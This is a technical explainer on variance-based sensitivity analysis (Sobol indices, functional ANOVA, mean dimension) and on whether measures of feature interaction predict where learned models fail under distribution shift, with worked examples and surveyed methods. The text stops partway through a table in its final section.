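# Can variance-based sensitivity analysis predict where learned models fail under distribution shift?

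## What are Sobol indices, and what would they have to predict?

Sobol indices measure how much each input of a model, or each combination of inputs, contributes to the variance of the model's output. Each index is a share of that variance, so it lies between 0 and 1. If rainfall has an index of 0.7 in a model of river height, rainfall on its own accounts for 70% of the variance in the heights the model produces. The indices are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' (1926–2025). They belong to sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs, and engineers use them to find out which uncertain quantities matter.

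A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to an output, so we can compute its Sobol indices. They attribute some of the output's variance to single inputs and some to combinations of inputs. The part due to combinations may seem fragile, because a model that has learned how to handle a particular combination of five features may have little basis for its predictions once those features combine differently. Whether the indices can predict such failures before the model is used on new data depends on exactly what they measure and on the kind of failure.

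Sobol indices measure global sensitivity, which covers the whole range of inputs at once. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) contrasts this with local sensitivity, which uses a derivative to measure how fast the output changes at one input point. Sobol indices are averages over a distribution of inputs, and much of what follows depends on that.

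### The functional ANOVA

Let $f$ be a function of $d$ inputs that vary independently, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. The functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance") splits $f$ into a constant, one-variable effects, two-variable interactions and so on:

$$f(x) = \sum_{u \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_u(x).$$

Here $f_\varnothing$ is the constant, $f_j$ is the effect of $x_j$ alone, and $f_{jk}$ is the interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$. There is one term for every subset $u$ of the inputs, $2^d$ in all, and one builds them from the bottom up. The constant is the average of $f$. To get $f_j$, hold $x_j$ fixed, average $f$ over everything else, and subtract the constant. To get $f_{jk}$, hold both inputs fixed, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two one-variable effects. In general, for a subset $u$,

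$$f_u(x) = \mathbb{E}\big(f(x)\mid x_u\big) - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v(x).$$

An interaction term therefore contains only what the smaller terms leave unexplained. The number of inputs in a term is its interaction order.

Each term apart from the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Take two different terms and multiply them: at least one input appears in one and not in the other, and averaging over that input makes the product vanish. So when one squares the whole sum to get the variance, all the cross-products drop out and a plain addition remains:

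$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \sigma_u^2, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \operatorname{Var}(f_u).$$

Everything else depends on this variance identity. It needs independent inputs, a requirement that *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) lists as a major limitation of the method.

The first-order Sobol index of input $j$ is the share of variance in its one-variable effect. The total Sobol index adds up every term in which the input takes part:

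$$S_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad T_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{u \ni j}\sigma_u^2.$$

The total index has a second interpretation, which is perhaps easier to remember. If we draw an input at random and then redraw only $x_j$, the average squared change in the output, divided by $2\sigma^2$, is $T_j$. We can therefore find $T_j$ without working out the individual terms.

First-order indices add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if $f$ is a sum of one-variable functions. Total indices add up to at least 1, because a pair counts once for each of its two members, a triple three times, and so on. That overcounting turns out to be useful. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, study the mean dimension of a function, which is its average interaction order weighted by variance share:

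$$\nu(f) = \sum_u |u|\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{j=1}^d T_j.$$

The left-hand sum runs over $2^d-1$ variances and the right-hand sum over only $d$ indices. Mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and $d$ for a function consisting of a single interaction among all its inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The four combinations of inputs are then equally likely.

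| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $2$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-2$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

The average output is 0 and the variance is $(4+0+4+0)/4 = 2$. With $x_1$ fixed at $+1$ the average output is 1, and with $x_1$ fixed at $-1$ it is $-1$. So the one-variable effect of $x_1$ is $x_1$, which has variance 1. With $x_2$ fixed at either value the average is 0, so $x_2$ has no effect of its own. The remaining term, $x_1x_2$, also has variance 1.

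So half the variance comes from $x_1$ alone and half from its interaction with $x_2$. The first-order indices are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The total indices are 1 for $x_1$, which appears in both terms, and 0.5 for $x_2$. The mean dimension is $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times2 = 1.5$, which is also the sum of the total indices.

Someone who looked only at the first-order indices would wrongly discard $x_2$, even though the output is 0 whenever $x_2$ is $-1$, whatever the value of $x_1$. The same problem arises with a standard test case, the Ishigami function $7\sin^2 x_2 + (1 + 0.1\,x_3^4)\sin x_1$, with each input uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The exact variances tabulated in *Plots for XAI* (Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt, 2025) give $x_3$ a first-order index of zero and a total index of about 0.24, all of it from the interaction with $x_1$.

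### The same thing under another name

The coin example was easy because $f$ was already a polynomial in the coins. In fact every function of $\pm1$ inputs is one. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that any such function has exactly one expression of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i\in S} x_i, \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big(f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i\Big),$$

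with one coefficient for every subset $S$ of the inputs. Computer scientists call this the Fourier expansion, or Fourier–Walsh expansion. For independent fair coins it is the functional ANOVA, term by term. The product over $S$ depends only on the inputs in $S$, and it averages to zero over each of them because a fair $\pm1$ coin averages to zero. Those two properties pin down the ANOVA terms uniquely, so the term for $S$ has to be $\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S} x_i$, and its variance is $\hat f(S)^2$. In the worked example one can read the answer off the formula: two coefficients, each equal to 1, each contributing a variance of 1.

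A second example is a majority vote among three voters, which as a polynomial is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$. Squaring the coefficients puts three quarters of the variance at order one and one quarter at order three. (O'Donnell's lecture notes mistakenly print one half for each.) These shares, listed by order, are the function's variance by interaction order. Each voter has a total index of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, which is also the chance that flipping that voter's ballot changes the result. This chance is known in the literature on Boolean functions as the voter's influence.

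The mean dimension of the vote is $0.75\times1+0.25\times3=1.5$, the same as for $x_1+x_1x_2$, even though the vote's only interaction is three-way and the other function's is pairwise. Because mean dimension is an average, functions with quite different interactions can have the same value. Parity, the product of all $n$ inputs, is the extreme case. Every first-order index is zero, every total index is 1, the mean dimension is $n$, and flipping any single input reverses the output. If high-order dependence is dangerous for any function, it should be dangerous for parity.

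The equivalence is exact only when the inputs are fair coin flips. The later textbook version, O'Donnell (2021), covers biased flips, where the same function's coefficients change with the bias.

### Where the tools come from, and what engineers ask of them

Sobol indices build on the analysis of variance, which Fisher and Mackenzie introduced in 1923 for experiments laid out on a finite grid of factors. Wassily Hoeffding extended it to general functions in 1948, and Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) describes how their methods differed. Hoeffding broke the function into parts by averaging and subtracting, which Owen calls an analysis, while Sobol' expanded it in a fixed set of basis functions and grouped the terms by the subset of inputs they depend on, which Owen calls a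 synthesis.

The sensitivity indices came later, in a Russian paper by Sobol' (1990), *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, which most people cite in its 1993 English translation. Looking back, Sobol' thought the definition "more or less evident" and saw the breakthrough in the algorithm, which estimates the indices by random sampling, using only values of $f$. Because it needs no access to the model's internals, the method was attractive for large simulations, and Andrea Saltelli, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was among those who took it up. *Sensitivity analysis for nonlinear mathematical models* (Saltelli and Sobol', 1995) applied it to a problem with four or eight variables that other available methods could not handle. Accounts differ on where the total index originated. Owen credits Sobol' in 1993, while Hoyt and Owen say Homma and Saltelli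 used it first, in 1996. The identity that relates mean dimension to the total indices comes from a 2006 paper by Liu and Owen.

Sobol' lists three uses for the indices, one of which is ranking the inputs. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the amounts of two chemical elements, both first-order indices may be small while the index of the pair is large, a sign that the output depends mainly on compounds of the two elements. Ranking the inputs by first-order indices alone would miss this.

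Sobol indices are also used to identify inputs that matter so little they can be fixed. If an engineer freezes a group of inputs with a small total index at a randomly chosen value, the resulting mean squared error, as a fraction of the output variance, is at least the group's total index and has at least a 50% chance of being less than three times that index. Sobol' gives an example function that is the product of eight one-variable factors, two of which vary widely and six only slightly. The inputs to the first two have first-order indices of 0.329 each, and the other six have 0.021 each. The largest interaction, between the two important inputs, has an index of 0.110. Hoyt and Owen's formula for product functions gives a mean dimension of about 1.24, so even a product of eight factors can be close to additive.

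The last use is dropping the high-order terms. The chemist Herschel Rabitz had suggested that in many scientific models the low-order interactions have nearly all the effect on the output. Sobol' showed how to check this. Cutting the decomposition off at some order loses a fraction of the variance exactly equal to the sum of the indices above that order.

These guarantees concern averages over the original distribution of inputs, so they may not hold when that distribution changes. For example, an effect of size 10 that appears only when two independent one-in-a-hundred events coincide adds about 0.01 to the variance, so an engineer could reasonably drop it. If the two events later begin to occur together every day, the simplified model will be off by about 10 each time they do.

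Sobol indices can be computed for a learned model without new mathematics. Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt computed them for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts median house values in 20,640 districts of California from eight features. Income, longitude and latitude had the largest indices, and the strongest interaction was between latitude and longitude, which makes sense because locating a town requires both. They add that the method assumes independent inputs, which may not hold for real data.

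### How data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air, makes the usual distinction between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and output. Here, changes in the inputs must be divided further, because the functional ANOVA treats single inputs and combinations of inputs differently.

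Suppose a model predicts a household's electricity use from the outdoor temperature, the hour of the day, and whether anyone is at home. A winter much colder than those in the training data changes a single feature, the temperature. In joint shift, features combine in new ways while each feature's own distribution stays much the same. This happens if the only resident moves from a day job to a night job and spends as many hours at home as before, but is now often home at noon, which used to be rare. In concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the correct output changes. For example, if the resident replaces a gas boiler with an electric heat pump, the household uses far more electricity on the same cold evening.

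Real shifts tend to combine changes in the inputs with concept shift, which *FLUXtrapolation* measures as the rise in a model's error that remains after accounting for the change in inputs. For one of its target quantities, this rise was pronounced when the test data came from other periods or temperatures, and smaller when they came from other places. Ranking the shifts by this rise gave a different order from ranking them by how far the inputs had moved.

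It also matters whether the new inputs lie inside the support of the training data, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. More cold days of a familiar kind are inside the support, but a temperature never recorded before is outside it, as is a combination of values that never occurred, even if each value is common on its own. *Towards understanding extrapolation* gives the example of a classifier that has seen dogs and must now recognise them with unfamiliar camera angles, lighting and backgrounds. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2023) points out that there are no guarantees outside the support without further assumptions, even for two-layer neural networks.

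Joint shift is where the hope for Sobol indices comes from, and a short calculation shows why. Let $P$ be the training distribution, with independent inputs, and $Q$ a new one in which every single input keeps its old distribution. Each one-variable effect averages to zero under $P$. It depends on one input only, so it still averages to zero under $Q$. The average output can therefore move only through the interactions:

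$$\mathbb{E}_Q(f) - \mathbb{E}_P(f) = \sum_{|u|\ge 2} \mathbb{E}_Q(f_u).$$

In the coin example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree nine times in ten while each remains a fair coin. The average of $x_1x_2$ is then 0.8, so the average of $f$ goes from 0 to 0.8. The average of an additive function would not change. In a related result about accuracy, Dong and Ma prove that models that are sums of arbitrary functions of separate features can extrapolate to unseen distributions under certain conditions on how the features vary together.

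### Three versions of the claim

Failure here means a loss of accuracy under natural shift, such as the shift caused by the night worker or the heat pump. A change in the average output doesn't by itself show failure, because the correct answers may have changed too. Overfitting and adversarial attacks are easy to confuse with this kind of failure. An overfitted model does badly on new data from its training distribution, while in an adversarial attack someone deliberately searches for the input change that does the most harm. High-order terms might well contribute to both, but evidence about either is at best indirect evidence about natural shift.

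With that settled, the claim that Sobol indices predict failure can mean three things, and they need separate tests.

Version (a) is the claim that models whose predictions rest on high-order terms fail more under shift than other models. To test it, one would take several models that are equally accurate on familiar data, compute their variance by interaction order, and see whether those with more variance at high orders lose more accuracy on shifted data. One problem is that the indices describe the model's output but not whether that output is right. If electricity use really does depend on the hour and on presence jointly, a model with that interaction is better than an additive model, which is wrong even before any shift. Another problem is concept shift. The heat pump changes neither the model nor its inputs, so every index stays the same while the error can grow without limit. Version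 (a) could therefore be true only of shifts in the inputs.

In version (b), the indices would show which inputs or combinations of inputs will cause a single model to fail. This is a new use for the engineer's ranking. A fair test would shift the inputs one at a time, or pair by pair, and compare the order of the accuracy losses with the order of the indices. Total indices seem likely to predict this better than first-order indices. In the worked example, $x_2$ has a first-order index of zero, yet if $x_2$ became stuck at $-1$, the output would be stuck at 0.

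Version (c) is the claim that decomposing a model's error over its operating conditions shows where it will fail. Operating conditions are the circumstances, such as light, weather or sensor wear, under which a system is meant to work. The function to decompose is now a failure indicator, equal to 1 where the system fails and 0 where it does not. This version takes more work, because someone has to list the conditions in advance and establish the right answers under them. But it deals with errors directly, so the calculation about joint shift now applies to failure rates. Suppose a camera system fails only in fog at night, half of all journeys are foggy, half are at night, and the two are independent. The system then fails on a quarter of its journeys, and a third of the failure indicator's variance is due to fog, a third to night and a third to their interaction. If fog instead comes only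 at night, with half of all journeys still foggy and half still at night, the failure rate doubles to 50%, whereas it drops to zero if fog comes only by day.

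## How is a trained model's reliance on feature combinations measured?

A model with $d$ inputs has $2^d-1$ ANOVA terms besides the constant. The forest that predicts Californian house values from eight features has 255, few enough to compute individually. A model with 20 inputs has about a million, and the network Hoyt and Owen studied, which reads handwritten digits from 784-pixel images, has more than $10^{236}$. Even computing only the pairwise terms takes a lot of computation, since 700 inputs form about 245,000 pairs. So nobody computes every term of a large model. One can instead estimate sums of many terms without separating them, or assume that only a few terms matter and search for those.

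### Indices from resampling

The sums come from running the model on pairs of inputs that agree in some coordinates and not in others. Draw a random input $a$ and an independent one $b$. Then build a hybrid $c_j$, which equals $a$ except that its $j$-th value comes from $b$. Now $a$ and $c_j$ differ only in $x_j$, while $b$ and $c_j$ have only $x_j$ in common, and

$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(a)-f(c_j)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad S_j = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(b)-f(c_j)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

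The total index uses the formula given earlier. For the first-order index, the average squared difference between the outputs at two independent inputs is $2\sigma^2$, and giving both inputs the same $x_j$ lowers it by exactly $2\sigma_j^2$.

The earlier example $f=x_1+x_1x_2$, which has variance 2, provides a check. Redrawing $x_2$ changes its value half the time, and each change moves the output by 2, so the average squared change is 2. Dividing by $2\sigma^2=4$ gives $T_2=0.5$, as before. Because the paired inputs share only $x_1$, they also give $S_1=1-0.5=0.5$.

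In practice, we replace the expectations with averages over $N$ draws. Each draw needs the model's output at $a$, at $b$ and at $d$ hybrids, for a total of $N(d+2)$ model calls. This total grows linearly with the number of inputs instead of doubling with each one. The gap $T_j-S_j$ is the share of variance due to interactions between $x_j$ and other inputs, but we can't tell from it which inputs those are or how many interact with $x_j$ at once.

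Mean dimension needs only the total indices, so an estimate of it is

$$\hat\nu = \frac{1}{2N\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^{(j)})\big)^2,$$

where $x_i^{(j)}$ is the point $x_i$ with its $j$-th value redrawn and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated output variance. Hoyt and Owen compared several ways to arrange the draws. Using a fresh pair of points for every difference costs $2Nd$ calls. A "radial" design, which compares each base point with $d$ neighbours, costs $N(d+1)$. "Winding stairs" changes one coordinate, keeps the new point, changes the next coordinate from there and so on, for $Nd+1$ calls.

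Designs that use fewer model evaluations can be less efficient, even per evaluation. A base point with an extreme output can inflate all $d$ of its differences together, and these errors add up in the sum. For a product of $d$ independent standard normal variables, with $d$ large, the radial design is only about $3/d$ times as efficient as the design that uses more evaluations, even after adjusting for the number of evaluations. The shared errors help when ranking inputs, because subtracting one index from another tends to cancel them.

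There is also a way to get at the variance by interaction order, which mean dimension compresses into a single number. Keep each input with probability $\rho$ and redraw it otherwise. A term of order $k$ contributes to the covariance between the old and new outputs only if all $k$ of its inputs survive, which happens with probability $\rho^k$. If $s_k$ is the share of variance at order $k$, then

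$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)}{\sigma^2}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\rho^k s_k.$$

For $\pm1$ inputs, this is the "noise stability" in O'Donnell's textbook. With $\rho=0.5$, it is 0.375 for $x_1+x_1x_2$ and about 0.406 for the three-voter majority, although the two functions have the same mean dimension. That difference is small, and a real model can have hundreds of possible orders. Solving for many shares from a noisy curve like this would greatly magnify the noise, so the method is best for separating low orders from the rest.

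### Mean dimension in image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen's digit network classified 98.5% of held-out images correctly. They drew its input pixels independently from 13 distributions, ranging from black-or-white noise to the grey values that each pixel takes in images of one particular digit. With a million draws, each distribution requires about 785 million runs of the network.

The network computes ten scores, one per digit, which a final softmax step turns into probabilities. The scores had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92 under all 13 distributions. Because every term has an order of at least one, a mean dimension of $\nu$ implies that at most $(\nu-1)/(k-1)$ of the variance can come from interactions of $k$ or more pixels. For a mean dimension of 1.92, this is about 10% for interactions of ten or more pixels and less than 1% for interactions of a hundred or more.

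Mean dimensions were higher after the softmax. With pixel values pooled from all the digits, the ten mean dimensions ranged from 3.4 to 8.8, and under one of the other distributions a value reached 36. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products can have a high mean dimension. For the digit 1, two of the estimates were 936 and 4,109, which is impossible because mean dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, here 784. The probability hardly varied under those two distributions, so the calculation divided by a variance close to zero. The same network can therefore look nearly additive or heavily interactive depending on whether mean dimension is measured before or after the softmax, and anyone ranking models by mean dimension has to choose which output to use first.

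In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) avoid made-up input distributions by replacing one value in an example from the data set with the same feature's value from another, randomly chosen example. This lets them study where in a network interactions arise. In networks trained on the Ishigami function, the average neuron in the first layer had a mean dimension of 1.01 before its ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and 1.19 after it. This increase is expected because a weighted sum of the inputs creates no interactions, but applying a nonlinear function to the sum does. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^2$ contains the term $2x_1x_2$. The choice of nonlinear function also matters. In an untrained network with 200 random inputs, the output had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with the smoother tanh function.

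They then compared three well-known architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet-5 is a small network, and the other two are more than a hundred layers deep.

| Network | Mean dimension | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |

The networks with more interactions made fewer errors on familiar data. Within the ResNet family, mean dimension rose from 6.14 at 18 layers to 7.65 at 50 and then levelled off at about 8, while test error barely changed. These results cover only familiar data, but they show why a test of version (a) has to compare models of equal accuracy. Comparing a LeNet with a ResNet would not separate the effect of reliance on interactions from that of general competence.

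These values are not comparable with those for the digit network because both the inputs and the output differ. Neighbouring pixels in the photographs are strongly correlated, so Hahn and colleagues used principal components as inputs. These are weighted sums of all the pixels, chosen to be uncorrelated with one another, so each input is a pattern spread across the whole picture. The output is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Uncorrelated components can still be dependent, however. In Hahn and colleagues' layer-by-layer results for LeNet-5, some averages fall below 1, one of them to 0.79, although a true mean dimension cannot be less than 1.

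### Masks over regions and words

Using fewer inputs also reduces the number of network runs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) divides a photograph into an 11 by 11 grid and fades each region towards black by a varying amount, so the inputs are the 121 amounts of fading. These amounts come from a Sobol' sequence (named after the same Sobol'), which covers the possible combinations more evenly than ordinary random numbers, so the averages settle with fewer samples. With $N=32$, the method needs $32\times(121+2)=3{,}936$ runs of the network per photograph.

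In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears affect the network's answer only in combination with an eye, so a total index detects them but a first-order index would not. To check how well their method ranked pixels by importance, Fel and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked pixels first and recorded how fast the network's score fell. Their method did slightly better than RISE, an earlier technique that uses about 8,000 runs of the network, and its ranking remained usable with 492 runs.

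These indices describe how the network responds when parts of one picture are hidden. They are calculated over a distribution of masks and don't account for the variety of photographs the network will receive in use. An experiment on film reviews shows how much the choice of masks matters. When the masks removed half of the words on average, the indices identified the important words less well than a much simpler method, deleting one word at a time. Fel and colleagues then changed the masks to remove far fewer words, keeping the same model and reviews, and the difference disappeared.

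Each word in a prompt can be kept or removed, so a language model's output on masked versions of the prompt is a function of $\pm1$ inputs and has a Fourier expansion. Kang and colleagues' SPEX (2025) uses this expansion for prompts with up to about a thousand parts. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and locates them with a technique from error-correcting codes, which still takes tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX, its successor from the same year, needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from them. This method depends on large high-order interactions being accompanied by lower-order ones among the same words, so it would fail on parity, which has no lower-order terms.

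### Trees of growing depth

Trees can also split a model's variance by order. A decision tree of depth $k$ tests at most $k$ features on the way to any prediction, so a sum of such trees has no ANOVA term above order $k$. We can train sums of trees to reproduce a network's outputs (distillation), first with depth one, then with depth two, and so on. If the inputs are independent, the best sum of depth-$k$ trees reproduces all the network's terms up to order $k$, and so captures a fraction $s_1+\dots+s_k$ of its variance.

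For $x_1+x_1x_2$, trees of depth one and two capture 50% and 100% of the variance. For the majority vote, trees of depth one, two and three capture 75%, 75% and 100%. Each increase with depth is the share of variance from terms of that order, so the vote's fraction doesn't rise at depth two because it has no pairwise terms. Real trees trained on finite data capture at most these fractions, so a poor fit at depth two could mean that the network has many high-order terms or that the trees needed more training.

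### Networks built from ANOVA terms

One can also build the model from the start as a sum of small networks, one for each feature and one for each pair. Such a sum is not unique. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ equals $-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$, so the effect of $x_1$ could slope upwards or downwards depending on where training stops. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ANOVA-TPNN, which builds every term from products of one-variable functions that each average to zero. Only the functional ANOVA satisfies that condition, so the decomposition is unique. The user still has to choose the terms in advance, and in practice stops at pairs. With 50 inputs, the third-order terms alone would require another 19,600 networks.

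In *Neural-ANOVA* (2024), Limmer, Udluft and Otte compute the integrals exactly. They train a network so that its derivative, taken once with respect to every input, matches the data. The network is then an antiderivative, so one can integrate over any set of inputs by evaluating it at the ends of their ranges. With five inputs, the full integral takes 32 evaluations, while numerical integration may need 10,000 or more. On the Ishigami function, the method estimated the single interaction's share of the variance at 0.256, against a true value of 0.244. But the number of evaluations doubles with each added input, and computing so many nested derivatives is slow. Limmer and colleagues found the speed and stability satisfactory up to about ten inputs.

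*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes a trained network, divides the range of each feature into bins, and fits a table of values for each feature and each pair of features to the network's outputs. This worked well on engineering data with few features, and less well on the internal features of image and text models. The results also depend on the number of bins. On a data set about aircraft wing noise, a score for ranking the pairs correctly (1 is perfect) fell from 0.98 with five bins to 0.85 with nine, because many bins then held too little data. Reliance on combinations of three or more features would show up in what the tables fail to fit, but that remainder also includes the error from binning.

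Two later methods search for the high-order terms. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a random search to add, delete and swap the features in each term. One type of move copies an existing term and adds a feature to the copy, so the search reaches higher orders while keeping the original term. They tested the method on Madelon, an artificial classification task with 500 features, most of them irrelevant. The most important term it found was an interaction of four features. The method's AUROC (a score for telling two classes apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.854, against 0.587 for ANOVA-TPNN. The four-way interaction is part of the task itself, like the joint effect of hour and presence on electricity use.

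The search is slow because it can't be trained on small batches of data. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) replaced it with ordinary training. Each block of the model takes a weighted sum of one-feature functions and passes it through a smooth step function. Training concentrates the weight on a few features, and the method drops any feature whose weight is 0.01 or less. The features left in a block form a candidate interaction, which can be of any order. With 300 inputs, one pass through the data took 0.45 seconds, while ANOVA-TPNN with every pair of inputs took more than an hour.

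SCAN scored 0.895 on Madelon, but the result depends heavily on how one handles a "temperature" setting that controls how many features each block keeps. With a fixed temperature and no weights shared across all blocks, the score was only 0.656. The designer partly determines the interaction orders of such a model. Those orders also describe only the new model, so to learn about an existing network, one would have to train SCAN on that network's outputs, as with the trees.

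### How far to trust an estimate

Running the model more often reduces sampling error, but errors in the model itself are harder to deal with. When running a simulator thousands of times is impractical, engineers often fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, and compute the indices from that. A common choice is polynomial chaos, a polynomial surrogate whose squared coefficients give the indices directly. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, worked out how a surrogate's error affects the indices. With noisy data, several common surrogates have a bound on the mean squared error that shrinks like $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of data points, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $p$ measures how smooth the function is. When $p=2$, halving the bound takes four times as much data with four inputs and 64 times as much with 20.

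This matters little if the indices are meant to describe the learned model, because one can run the model itself as often as the budget allows. It matters more if they are meant to describe the process that produced the data, because the learned model is then a surrogate for that process. Sometimes it is a good one. Hahn and colleagues' network for the Ishigami function had a mean dimension of 1.241 (the true value is 1.24), and about 200 training examples were enough to get close to the true value. They also trained a network on a simulator of leaks from a nuclear waste site, which has 12 uncertain inputs. The network's total indices agreed with published values for the simulator, and its mean dimension was about 2.1.

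Error bars on sensitivity indices are especially useful when data are scarce. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis* (Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan, 2026; first published in a journal in 2021) includes the learned model's uncertainty in the indices, so that each index comes with bounds. It does this for deep networks and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction), including some models constrained to respect known physics. In examples from 3D printing and lake temperature, the deep networks gave narrower bounds. I would not take this as a sign of greater accuracy, since an inaccurate model can also give narrow bounds.

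Retraining also adds some variation to the measured mean dimension. Hahn and colleagues report a mean dimension for ResNet-101 of 7.91 in one experiment and 8.06 in another, so a difference of 0.15 between two architectures would be weak evidence that one relies more on feature combinations than the other.

### The other meaning of "order"

Much of the literature on interactions in neural networks uses a different measure, derived from Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players. In machine learning, the players are features and the payoff is one prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of a feature is a weighted average of the change in $v(S)$ when that feature is added to $S$. Park, Kong and colleagues restate the result that, if the inputs are independent, Shapley values split each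 ANOVA term's value at the given input equally among the features in that term. In the example $x_1+x_1x_2$, at the point where both inputs are $+1$, the first feature gets $1+\tfrac12$ and the second gets $\tfrac12$.

For a pair of features $i$ and $j$, one can measure how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects when the features in $S$ are already known:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

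We then average this over all sets $S$ of $m$ other features, where $m$ is the context size. Papers often call $m$ the "order" of the interaction, which can be confusing because $m$ counts the features in the background, not the features in an ANOVA term.

With independent inputs, $v(S)$ is the sum of the ANOVA terms whose features are all in $S$. So $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the sum of the terms that contain both $i$ and $j$ and whose other features, if any, are in $S$. The pairwise term has no other features, so it counts in full at every context size. A three-way term counts only if its third feature is in $S$, which has probability $m/(d-2)$ when $S$ is a random set of $m$ of the other $d-2$ features.

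Here are three functions of ten fair $\pm1$ coins. The last three columns give the size of the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ at different context sizes.

| Function | Interaction order | $m=0$ | $m=4$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the largest context size, all three look the same, so strong "high-order interactions" reported at $m=8$ may come from only a product of two features. The change from one column to the next is more informative because only terms of order three or more can cause it.

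Replacing the unknown features with one fixed baseline value, such as a black pixel, takes less computation than averaging over them, but it also changes the answer. The last function in the table is purely a ten-way interaction. If every unknown coin is set to $+1$ and the input has $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal to $-1$, then at context size zero $v$ is 1 when neither coin is known, $-1$ when only one is, and 1 when both are. The measured interaction between the two coins is therefore $1+1+1+1=4$, whereas averaging gives 0.

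## Do the indices still hold when inputs are correlated or their distribution changes?

A Sobol index depends on both a function and the distribution of its inputs, so it can change when the distribution changes even if the function stays the same.

The product $x_1x_2$ gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Let both inputs be $+1$ or $-1$, independently, but give each a mean of $m$, so that each is $+1$ with probability $(1+m)/2$. The average output is $m^2$, and the squared output is always 1, so the variance is $1-m^4$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed, the average output is $mx_1$. Its one-variable effect is therefore $m(x_1-m)$, which has variance $m^2(1-m^2)$, and the same goes for $x_2$. This leaves the interaction $(x_1-m)(x_2-m)$, with variance $(1-m^2)^2$, so its share of the total is

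$$\frac{(1-m^2)^2}{1-m^4}=\frac{1-m^2}{1+m^2}.$$

| Mean $m$ | Chance of $+1$ | First-order index of each input | Share of the interaction | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.20 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.39 | 22% | 1.22 |

When $x_2$ is nearly always $+1$, the product nearly always equals $x_1$, so most of the variance looks additive. This is a problem for version (a), the claim that models relying on high-order terms fail more under shift. A model trained where $m=0.8$ would seem to rely little on combinations of inputs, but if the inputs later became balanced, its output would depend only on their combination.

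The ranking of inputs can also change. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2017) decomposes the Ishigami function from earlier under three distributions, each with independent inputs.

| Distribution of each input | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | $x_3$ alone | $x_1$ with $x_3$ | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
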